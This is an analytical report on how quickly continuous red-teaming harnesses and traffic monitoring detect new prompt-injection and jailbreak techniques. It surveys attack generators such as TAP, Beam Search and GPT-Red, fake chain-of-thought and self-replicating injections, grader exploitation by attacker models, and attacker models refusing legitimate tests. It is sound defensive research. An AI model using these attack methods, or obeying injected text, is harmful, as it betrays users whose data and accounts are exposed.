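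Some evidence points in the other direction. Researchers and developers had already widely fuzzed and audited the image programs ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick before the two joined OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and February 2018. *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that the service began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425. This supports continuous testing, but the schedule doesn't explain the whole result, because the projects also gained Google's computing power.

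### The cost of finding one more

A company might hope to find harder techniques by running its harness more often. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how extra computing power affects the discovery of vulnerabilities in almost three hundred programs. In a simulation with 512 times as many machines, the time to find the same known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. They simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times and assumed no coordination overhead, so this speedup follows from the method.

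Their result for new vulnerabilities is more informative. Finding each additional one took exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for every new bug within the same 24 hours. Their explanation is a model in which every bug has its own probability, pᵢ, that a single random input reveals it. After n inputs, the expected number of bugs found is:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term in the sum is the chance that at least one of the n inputs reveals bug i. Testing finds the bugs with high probabilities almost immediately, and the remaining bugs are harder to find.

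A harness might have a 10% chance per run of detecting one technique, 1% for the next, 0.1% for the next, and so on. On average, the first three take 10, 100 and 1,000 runs to find. Running the harness ten times a day instead of once cuts the average detection time for the first technique from ten days to one. But over a quarter, it finds only one more technique on average. The company pays ten times as much for testing, and in return it finds that extra technique and detects the ones it would have found anyway much sooner.

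Strictly, the formula applies only to fuzzers that do not learn from earlier inputs. Böhme and Falk's experiments used fuzzers that do learn, by keeping inputs that reach new code, and in most experiments the computing effort required still rose at least exponentially. It is an open question whether the same holds for a harness that adapts its attacks to a language model's replies.

### What carries over to AI systems

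The fuzzing results support frequent testing for weaknesses that are introduced by a change and belong to a known type. For example, if a new version of an assistant starts obeying instructions in web pages that the previous version ignored, a test harness that runs daily and includes that kind of attack has a good chance of finding the problem within days.

The 5-day median itself is unlikely to apply to AI systems. Fuzzers can try hundreds or thousands of inputs a second, while a harness has to wait for a language model to answer each attack and a judge to read the answer. A crash is also easier to recognize than a reply that shows an attack succeeded. If the judge misses half the successful attacks, p can fall by almost half, which would raise the expected latency in the example above from 22.5 to about 42 days.

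The most important difference is in what counts as new. A fuzzer looks for well-known kinds of fault, such as a program writing outside its own memory, in code that keeps changing. The bugs it reports are new examples of classes that are usually decades old. Keller and colleagues found that only 9.2% of OSS-Fuzz bugs were of the same type as a publicly reported vulnerability in the same project, and concluded that fuzzers miss many types of vulnerability. The short delays in fuzzing therefore mostly reflect how long it takes to find a known kind of weakness in a new place, which is a poor guide to how soon a harness would find a new class of attack.

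## How does a continuous harness find and handle a new attack?

A continuous harness needs a supply of attacks, a copy of the system to run them on, and a judge to decide which ones worked. People or programs then remove duplicates, confirm the remaining findings, enter them in a catalogue, repair the weakness and add the attack to the static suite. The steps up to judging largely determine p, the chance that a run finds a given technique. The time from judging to a confirmed report is d, the reporting time. Repair counts towards time to remediate instead.

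### Sources of attacks

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources Google uses to find new attacks on Workspace, its suite of office applications, in which the Gemini model reads users' emails and documents. The sources are human red teams, automated red teaming, rewards for outside researchers, and public reports of attacks. Only the automated red teaming can run on a harness's schedule. Outside researchers choose when to report, and a public report may come after attackers have started using the technique. Google also invites researchers to attack some features before release.

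OpenAI uses a similar mix. It runs a bug bounty, and its internal and external red teams have spent thousands of hours on prompt injection. It also feeds techniques from real attacks into its automated testing for Atlas, its web browser.

When a company works out what its harness has detected, it matters where each technique was first found. If monitoring picks up a technique in live traffic and the harness then produces 500 variants of it, monitoring made the detection, and the harness only helped to show how far the weakness extends.

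Google DeepMind also produced its first successful injections against Gemini by hand, as Shi, Lin and colleagues report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The team turned to automation because people couldn't keep up with the rapid arrival of new models and the variation in results between attempts.

### Generating attacks

The simplest method is to start from known attacks. For the agent in Google's Chrome browser, security researchers write a varied set of attacks and language models expand it (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. This kind of harness can quickly find new places where a known technique works,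 but its attacks tend to stay close to the ones it started with. Anthropic relies on human testers for more creative attacks.

The Gemini harness of 2025 had four generators:

- Actor-Critic uses one model to write an injection and another to suggest improvements, guided by how likely the target is to obey.
- Beam Search adds random fragments of text to a plain malicious request and keeps those that make the target more likely to comply.
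- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only the target's replies. It develops several versions of an injection at once and drops the least promising.
- Linear Generation rewrites successful injections for new scenarios and can produce thousands of them, mainly as training data.

All four adjust their attacks to the target's behaviour, but they work towards goals the testers set in advance, such as getting Gemini to email a user's passport number to the attacker. They therefore can't find a technique that causes a kind of harm the testers didn't think to include.

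OpenAI trained its own attacker for Atlas, whose agent can click and type on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming had found simpler failures, such as a single unwanted action.

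Training can also make an attacker repetitive. OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies in early experiments with a single defender. Training against many defenders with different strengths made its attacks more varied. A harness with a narrow attacker keeps missing the same techniques, like a human team that misses the same fifth of them every quarter.

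The more complex attacks appeared only late in training. One was the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which the injected text imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target mistakes it for its own. Earlier in training, attackers tried blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. A harness can therefore run every night and have almost no chance of finding a technique until its attacker has had enough training. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, so OpenAI could hardly repeat it every night. The time to detect the hardest techniques may depend on the weeks or months between one trained attacker and the next.

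An attacker built on an ordinary model may also refuse to attack. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026), Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, co-author of a paper from the security firm Dreadnode, says he has seen this in legitimate tests because the model classified the tester's goal as harmful. Unless the harness counts refusals separately, an overnight run in which the attacker kept refusing will look as if it found no weaknesses.

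### Running the attacks

Before the Atlas attacker submits a final injection, it sends a candidate to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the injection. The simulator returns a trace, the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and repeats the process several times. The trace is much more useful than a pass or fail result because it can show where the agent began to treat the injection as suspicious.

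OpenAI doesn't disclose these reasoning traces to outside users, so its attacker should need fewer attempts than an outsider to find the same weakness. It may also find attacks that few outsiders would have discovered.

OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that did not appear in OpenAI's human red-team campaign or in outside reports. This is good evidence that the harness can add to OpenAI's other sources, but it is hard to tell how much. OpenAI doesn't say how many such strategies the attacker found or how long the human campaign lasted, and the human testers may have missed some strategies because they were pursuing other goals. OpenAI also calls the attacks that prompted its December 2025 security update a "new class" without saying what counts as one.

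Wallace and colleagues considered the fake chain-of-thought attack new when their attacker found it, but another group of researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. The attack was therefore more than a quirk of OpenAI's tests, though the harness may have found it little or no earlier than outsiders did.

A simulator can also differ from the real product. Some of the attacks it finds will then fail on the product, and it will miss others that would work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports one encouraging test, on a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

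The harness must also specify where the attacker can place its text. In each attempt, GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files. This keeps the tests realistic, because a real attacker may control one web page but not the browser's search tool. But a harness that allows changes to only one calendar entry at a time could not find the invitation attack described earlier, which needs several entries.

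Running the attacks also takes time. Dreadnode's agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, a mid-sized model from 2025, in about three hours, but a comprehensive assessment takes days. If a company's full set of tests takes four days, the harness tests each technique only once every four days, even though it runs continuously.

Adaptive attacks need many queries to the target. Against Gemini 2.0, TAP usually needed at most a few thousand queries to develop an injection, while one Beam Search attack needed 125,188. If each reply takes ten seconds and the harness can run 50 queries at once, 2,500 queries take about eight minutes and 125,188 take about seven hours. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection at less than $10, and a real attacker would have to spend the same.

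### Judging the results

In the Gemini email tests, an attack counts as successful only if the model calls the right function, with the attacker's address and the private information in the body of the message. A program can check this almost instantly and should rarely raise a false alarm. But a strict rule is likely to miss a new attack that succeeds in an unexpected way. This check ignores the subject line, for example, so an attack that leaked a passport number there would presumably count as a failure.

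The rule also makes it hard to recognise near misses. In some tests, Gemini sent the email with "PLACEHOLDER" in place of the private information, and Shi and colleagues could not tell whether such injections were worth developing. For TAP, they scored each reply by how closely it resembled the intended function call.

A jailbreak rarely has one correct output, so GPT-Red's training scores replies against a rubric. A rubric can recognize more kinds of success, but the attacker can earn rewards by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Even simple rules have this problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, the target was told not to use symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

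If the judge misses a successful attack, the harness has to find the technique again on another night. Somebody also has to investigate each false alarm. Suppose a harness makes 2,000 attempts a night, of which five succeed, and the judge catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That leaves about 25 findings to check the next morning, about 20 of which are false.

### Duplicates and human triage

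A long list of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that training on more prompt injections made agents easier to hijack, and warns that repeated attacks can inflate a red team's results.

The earlier test for a new class, whether the existing defences stop the attack, is a more useful way to identify duplicates than comparing their wording. Comparing wording catches only close copies, so it misses an injection's French translation, which uses the same technique. It can also group injections that are worded similarly but work in different ways.

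Running an attack against several models can also help. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had developed against each of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggested that GPT-Red had found different strategies for different models. This evidence is only indirect, because a small change in wording can also make an attack fail.

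Keeping too many findings is safer than keeping too few. Checking a duplicate takes an analyst a few minutes, but a program that merges a new class of attack with an old one may hide the new class until an attacker uses it.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that triaging one security report for an ordinary Chrome bug has historically taken 5 to 30 minutes or more. If checking a finding from the harness takes as long, the 25 findings above would take between 2 and 12.5 hours. An analyst who works eight hours a day could keep up at 5 minutes per finding, but at 30 minutes the backlog would grow by 4.5 hours a day. After 30 working days, a new finding would wait almost 17 working days to be checked. d would then have grown from hours to weeks, even though the harness still ran every night.

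In one such surge, Google had received more Chrome bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. It increasingly uses automated systems to filter out spam and duplicates, reproduce bugs and assign them to engineers. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month. Reports of attacks on AI systems may be harder to handle automatically, since many of these attacks work only on some attempts.

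### The vulnerability catalogue

All four of Google's sources for Workspace feed a single catalogue. This lets Google's security teams see when an outside researcher and the harness have found the same attack. The teams reproduce each new vulnerability, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

An analyst who tries to reproduce an intermittent attack only once or twice may discard a real finding. The catalogue therefore needs a rule for how many attempts to make before rejecting a finding.

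A catalogue is also a good place to store the dates needed to calculate detection latency. When Chrome's automated triage reports a bug, it includes the date the bug first appeared. Gavish does not mention a similar entry in the Workspace catalogue.

Google then uses a tool called Simula to generate synthetic variants of the attacks in the catalogue, and uses these variants to train and test its defences. Gavish reports that the new workflow "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%". The figure covers variants generated after Google has discovered an attack, so it is not evidence that Google detects new attacks faster.

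### Repair

The quickest fix for Workspace is a configuration change. Google can require the user's confirmation before an action, restrict which tools the assistant can use together, or block text that matches a fixed pattern. Gavish says these "point fixes" take effect faster than a model update, but gives no times for either. A fixed pattern may block only the variant Google found, so other attacks of the same class could still work.

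Retraining takes longer but can protect against more variants. In adversarial training, a developer trains the model to respond correctly to attacks that worked on it or on earlier versions. Google DeepMind used this method for Gemini 2.5 and tested the result with three of its adaptive attacks, without the other safeguards around the model:

| Attack success rate | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
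| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues describe as a reduction of about 47%. The training helped even in the calendar tests, which used a tool absent from the training data, but TAP still succeeded there almost every time.

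A much simpler change worked better against TAP in the calendar tests. When a warning not to reveal private information followed the untrusted text, TAP succeeded only 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. A developer can add this warning without retraining the model. But it may stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple tests than it would against more complex attacks.

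OpenAI trains new versions of the Atlas agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the attack traces to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. By the time it published its December 2025 account, all Atlas users had a model trained against the attacks that the harness had recently found. With GPT-Red and its predecessors, OpenAI extended this approach to its main models. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026.

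Some repairs limit the damage from an attack without making it less likely to succeed. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents in a simulation copying the instructions into their own emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI plans to train future models against this, and that outside commentators advise companies to limit which agents can write or send anything. OpenAI has also recommended designing agents so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm. Such limits work even before anyone has detected the attack.

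A repair may also take time to reach users. For ordinary Chrome bugs, triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days in total, but users remain exposed until they restart the browser. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can avoid this last delay.

### Adding attacks to the static suite

After the repair, the attack joins the static suite. For the Chrome agent, Google uses the success rate of its test attacks to check whether engineering changes have reopened old weaknesses.

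A good score on old attacks can be misleading. Google DeepMind's set of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Attacks adapted to Gemini 2.5 did much better, so Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) warns that testing defences only against static attacks gives "a false sense of security".

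The score means even less if the model was trained on the same attacks or close copies of them. Google divides its synthetic Workspace data into training and validation sets, but Gavish doesn't say whether all variants of an attack go into the same set. If variants are split between the sets, a defence could do well on the validation set because it was trained on very similar examples.

OpenAI set a harder test for GPT-5.6 by training it on the weaker half of a group of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. OpenAI also excluded some kinds of task from the training. But the same attacker produced both halves, so the result is weak evidence about techniques that GPT-Red cannot find. The Gemini tests had a similar limitation, because Google DeepMind used the same attack algorithms for training and testing.

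### Missing dates

Neither OpenAI's account of Atlas nor Gavish's account of Workspace gives a discovery date or a time to detect. OpenAI says it is finding new strategies before they appear "in the wild", which would mean a negative latency when counted from the first real attack. Checking this would require the date the harness found each strategy and the date someone first used it in a real attack, if anyone has.

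The later accounts of GPT-Red give no date for the discovery of the fake chain-of-thought attack either, and they differ on whether OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors in training with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3. Cross dates OpenAI's disclosure of the self-copying injections to 25 September 2026, but they may have been discovered much earlier.

OpenAI could probably calculate some of these latencies. A harness can record the time of every attempt, and Wallace and colleagues have run some of GPT-Red's attacks on earlier GPT-5 models, where the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often. The fake chain-of-thought attack worked on GPT-5.1, so that weakness was at least as old as the model. The time from GPT-5.1's release to the attack's discovery would be a detection latency for a new technique, which all these accounts omit.

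## Does automated testing find new classes of attack or variants of known ones?

Automated testing is very good at making known kinds of attack work on a particular target, but there is much less evidence that it finds new classes. A test harness can detect a new class of attack only if it can produce one. OpenAI claims that its automated attackers have found new strategies, but most published experiments test the easier task of making a known kind of attack work.

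### Human and automated attackers on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where users try to break language models that its operators have deliberately protected. In several challenges, the user has to get the model to reveal a secret string. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges over 400 days. They work for Dreadnode, the security firm that runs Crucible and also develops automated red-teaming tools.

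The study counts each user's work on each challenge as one case:

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Only by hand | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With some automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| – by hand and with automation | 187 | 63.1% |
| – only with automation | 160 | 76.9% |

In more than half of the cases behind the 69.5% score, the user combined automation with manual work, so the idea that succeeded may have come from the user.

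Users also chose their own method. Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate a hard challenge, which could distort the comparison. But the mix of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. Based on the success rates for each challenge, the manual users would have solved about 48% of the mix faced by users who automated, almost exactly the share they solved of their own mix.

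Differences between the users are harder to remove. Someone who writes a script for a challenge probably has more skill and patience than someone who tries three prompts and leaves, whom the study counts as a manual failure. The way the study separates the two groups adds to the problem. It first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of 10 or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then handled less obvious cases, but the number of requests remained the classifier's strongest indicator. The study therefore partly compares people who made many attempts with people who made few.

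The number of attempts alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the table. About 2% of all attempts on Crucible succeeded, and the average manual session had eight attempts. At 2% per attempt, eight independent attempts have a 15% chance of at least one success, while 100 have an 87% chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that automation produces better attack ideas, though a company may not mind, since persistence is much of what it pays for in a harness.

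When they succeeded, manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated users took 11.6. (Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, but the two medians give a ratio of 7.7.) They suggest that intuition helps people on creative challenges. Their breakdown by challenge type doesn't clearly support this, because manual users were 13 minutes faster on challenges the study classes as systematic exploration, where automation should do best. A simpler explanation, which they also give, is that people don't bother to write a script for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

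Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not measure the discovery of new classes, because a Crucible challenge gives the user a goal and the website automatically confirms only whether the user has reached it. In one automated session, 613 attempts failed before the last one worked, using a slight rewording of an approach the session had been trying all along. A person would probably have given up on that approach much earlier. In another challenge, a user working by hand succeeded on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as something harmless. Both are good attacks, but they could succeed without being new to anyone except the user.

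### Combining known attacks

Dreadnode's agent mainly combines known techniques. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the agent's library of more than 45 attack algorithms, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 scoring methods. An operator describes the aim in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from the library, runs the attacks and writes up the results. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, using three algorithms and five transformation settings on 68 harmful goals, and made 7,727 attempts in total.

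The headline success rate of 85% is too high. It comes from counting 573 "findings" in 674 attacks, but the paper also reports that Llama Scout refused 253 of the attacks. That leaves 421 that succeeded at least partly, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. The rate for full jailbreaks was 59.5%. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can share the biases of the models they evaluate.

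Llama Scout was also an easy target. By the paper's count, attacks that left the prompt untransformed succeeded 80% of the time. When familiar attacks work this well, an agent has no need to invent new ones, so we can't tell from this test whether it could.

The agent's reports would not have identified a new class of attack in any case, because the software automatically labels each finding by the type of goal and the algorithm used, then assigns it to existing entries in ATLAS, the OWASP list and other frameworks. An attack that worked by an unfamiliar mechanism would have received the same label as the others. An analyst would have had to read the transcripts to notice the difference.

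A library of known attacks is most likely to produce something new when attacks are combined. Two techniques together may get past a defence that stops each one separately. A library of this size contains about 20,000 pairs of one algorithm and one transformation, and Help Net Security notes that the catalogue has outgrown any operator's ability to navigate it fluently. A harness can try far more of these pairs than a person can, but at the pace of the Llama Scout test, running every pair against all 68 goals would take about 255 days.

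Dheekonda and colleagues say that no fixed catalogue can cover every possible attack. They did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and their claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours is based on their own experience, not a timed comparison. The claim is plausible for the work they describe, which is mostly writing code to set up and run attacks.

The bottleneck has moved from running attacks to triaging the results. Three hours of testing produced 573 findings. If each took an analyst 5 to 30 minutes, Google's range for an ordinary Chrome bug report, checking them all would take between 48 and 287 hours. Many would be duplicates that an analyst could dismiss quickly, since the agent attacked each goal about ten times. Even so, making the agent twice as fast would save only an hour and a half. New classes of attack also take an analyst longer to understand than other findings.

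### Attacks that adapt to a defence

Attacks on Llama Scout don't show how well automation works against a stronger defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a scoring mistake.

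Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search, in which a language model proposed changes to earlier attacks, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in an online competition with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

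The human attackers succeeded in every scenario they were given, while the static attacks succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, and describe existing automated methods as slow, expensive and difficult to tune. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. But few companies could assemble 500 human attackers every quarter, and the study does not compare people and programs given equal time or money. It also predates the trained automated attackers of 2026, such as GPT-Red.

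For defences that change the model's prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defence. They say they carefully applied existing ideas and did not propose a fundamentally new attack. The search therefore got past these defences mostly with variants of known attacks.

This complicates the earlier test, under which an attack belongs to a new class if the defence that stops the known attack wouldn't stop it. If a defence detects only the wording of old attacks, almost any rewording gets past it and would count as a new class. The test works only when the defence blocks the mechanism of the attack. Otherwise, somebody has to explain how the new attack works and show that the explanation differs from those already in the catalogue. A company that skips this step could report hundreds of new classes after one night of adaptive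 testing.

### Harnesses that look for new techniques

Some harnesses add to their own attack libraries. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes one that searches an academic database for papers on jailbreaking from the past year. It scores the papers, implements the promising attacks, tests them and keeps the ones that work. This could considerably shorten the time to detect a technique that is public but new to the defender. If the harness searched once a week, it would find a new paper three or four days after it appeared, on average, and would then need time to build and test the attack. The search would still not find techniques that attackers share only in private.

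The same harness also tries to go beyond published attacks by extracting their underlying principles and combining them in new ways. Other systems learn which combinations work. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested an attacking agent with a set of attack skills on customer relationship management software. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time on its first try, over 85% within three tries and nearly always within ten. Three independent tries at 37% would give only 75%, so the agent was probably learning from its failures. No single strategy dominated, and the paper concludes that a harness needs a varied set of skills it can combine. However, these results only show how many tries the agent needs to reach a goal with skills it already has.

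In *autoresearch*, a language-model agent writes new attack software, tests it and uses the results to write a better version. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents the code for existing attack algorithms, their past results and a fixed computing budget. The agents' algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Some also worked on a model they had not been developed for, which had been trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The algorithms need access to the target's internal workings, which a developer has for its own models but an outside attacker usually lacks.

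This is strong evidence that agents can improve automated attacks without much human help. But the paper says that "genuinely new ideas are rare", and that most of those it found were ways for a stuck search to escape. A better search algorithm can find the same sort of attack in fewer attempts, which raises the per-run detection probability but does not necessarily expand the kinds of attack the harness can find. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies autoresearch to agents already in use and reports vulnerabilities in them, but these could still belong to known classes of attack.

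OpenAI's claim that its automated attackers found strategies missing from its human campaign remains the most direct evidence that automated testing can discover new classes of attack. The claim is consistent with these studies if training and large amounts of computing power let an attacker do more than recombine a library of known attacks, but none of the studies tests this.

People also still decide what the harness should look for. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that automation takes over some of the tedious work, such as running each prompt several times to see how often it fails. Automation doesn't determine what kind of failure to test for, which was also a limit of the Gemini harness.

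### Hours of effort and days of latency

Results like "about three hours" measure time spent testing, not time to detection. Dreadnode's agent took three hours after an operator had started it, and solve times on Crucible run from a user's first attempt to the successful one. Neither figure includes the wait before anyone started testing or the time to get a confirmed report to an engineer. Nasr and colleagues say they were not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break, so their success rates don't measure the effort required either.

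For a technique that the testers are able to find, the three parts add up as follows:

Latency = wait before testing starts + (hours of effort needed / hours worked per day) + reporting time

Suppose a technique takes 30 hours of expert work to find, and a quarterly exercise provides six hours of work a day for ten days. Testers find the technique after five days. With the earlier averages of 45.5 days of waiting and 14 days of reporting, the latency is 45.5 + 5 + 14 = 64.5 days. If better tools halve the effort to 15 hours, the latency falls only to 62 days.

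A small increase in the effort needed to find a technique can have a much larger effect on latency. If the technique takes 70 hours to find, the exercise ends ten hours too soon. Even if the testers resume where they stopped, they don't find it until the next exercise, and the latency is about 152 days. A harness that runs every day avoids this jump because it can continue the next morning, provided it records what it has tried.

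Attackers don't have to wait for a fixed exercise, so they could complete the same 70 hours of work sooner. Twenty people working four hours each could put in 80 hours in a day, if they can divide the work. Hours of effort are a good measure of how hard an attack is to find, and a company can use them to compare two versions of a system. To convert effort into elapsed time, the company also needs to know who is searching and when they started.

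### Is there always another attack to find?

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the lead author of its taxonomy of attacks, argues that no defence can stop every attack. If that is right, developers will always have to keep looking for new ones. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents a proof based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

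The proof treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It uses a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and goes roughly like this:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces a longer one.
2. Take the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
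3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The length of this search program grows only with the logarithm of n. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. He gives a similar proof for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but too large for anyone to test them all.

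The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof as it stands. The checker cannot verify a fact about the length of programs that output a prompt. Whether the prompt breaks the policy is a separate question, and step 3 even assumes that the search program can go through the forbidden prompts one by one. If a filter blocked every prompt, the checker still couldn't verify the statements about program length, but no attack would get through. Such a filter would be useless, so a proof that guardrails must fail has to require that the system still answers legitimate requests. This proof doesn't include that requirement.

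No critic seems to have published a reply to Vassilev, but Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* objects to arguments of this kind in general. It examines three other impossibility results and finds that each concerns an idealised system, while popular accounts apply it to real ones. It recommends asking what the proof models and whether real systems satisfy its assumptions. Those questions are useful here because a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it.

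A result about harmful output, rather than program length, comes closer to the practical problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that take a certain amount of computation to solve. The result doesn't rule out a slower filter, or a defence that uses the model's internal workings.

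Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his proof. In a summary that NIST released in June 2026, he recommends three things: red teams that constantly search for new adversarial prompts, guardrails that are continuously updated with what the red teams find, and operations that limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. The 12 broken defences support this advice better than Gödel's theorem does, because they are real defences that failed. Shi and colleagues' figure of under $10 for an injection suggests that the cost is still far below what attackers can afford, at least on older systems.

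Vassilev also points out that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt that works. It gives defenders no method either, so it can't be used to predict how long their search will take. In the earlier examples, a daily harness could need weeks or years, depending on its chance of finding the technique in each run. The theorem implies only that there could always be another attack to find, which applies equally to a company that tests once a quarter and one that tests every night.

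## How soon does monitoring of live traffic notice a new technique?

If testers miss a technique, monitoring can still detect it when somebody uses it. One advantage over testing is that the defender only has to recognise attacks, not invent them. Detection is faster when attackers use the technique often and the monitor is likely to flag each use. Somebody then has to separate the real attacks from the false alarms.

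### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Companies rarely release their users' conversations, so Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a substitute dataset from public sources for *JailbreaksOverTime*. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

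The other 3,000 are partly simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where users voted jailbreaks up or down. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 of its jailbreaks from archived copies and drew ten at random for each day. They assumed that half of attackers choose among the most popular jailbreaks and the other half among those gaining votes fastest. Each jailbreak is a template with a gap for a harmful request, which they filled with a different request each time. The dataset is therefore only an estimate of which jailbreaks people were using on a given day.

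Each JailbreakChat entry starts on its peak day, when it received the most net votes, and the dataset excludes all earlier votes. This start date is late, since some people could have been using the jailbreak for weeks by then. The data therefore can't show how quickly a monitor would catch a jailbreak while only a few people know it, which is when early detection would do the most good.

### How a detector ages

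Piet and colleagues trained a small language model to classify prompts as jailbreaks or harmless from the text alone. A version trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% over the whole dataset at a false positive rate of 1%.

A rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% lets 27 times as many jailbreaks through, but its effect on time to detect depends on which ones the detector misses. A detector with a 5.5% miss rate might miss one in 18 uses of every jailbreak, in which case it will still flag almost any new one on the first or second use. It might instead miss every use of a single jailbreak that makes up 5.5% of all jailbreak attempts, and then it will never notice that one.

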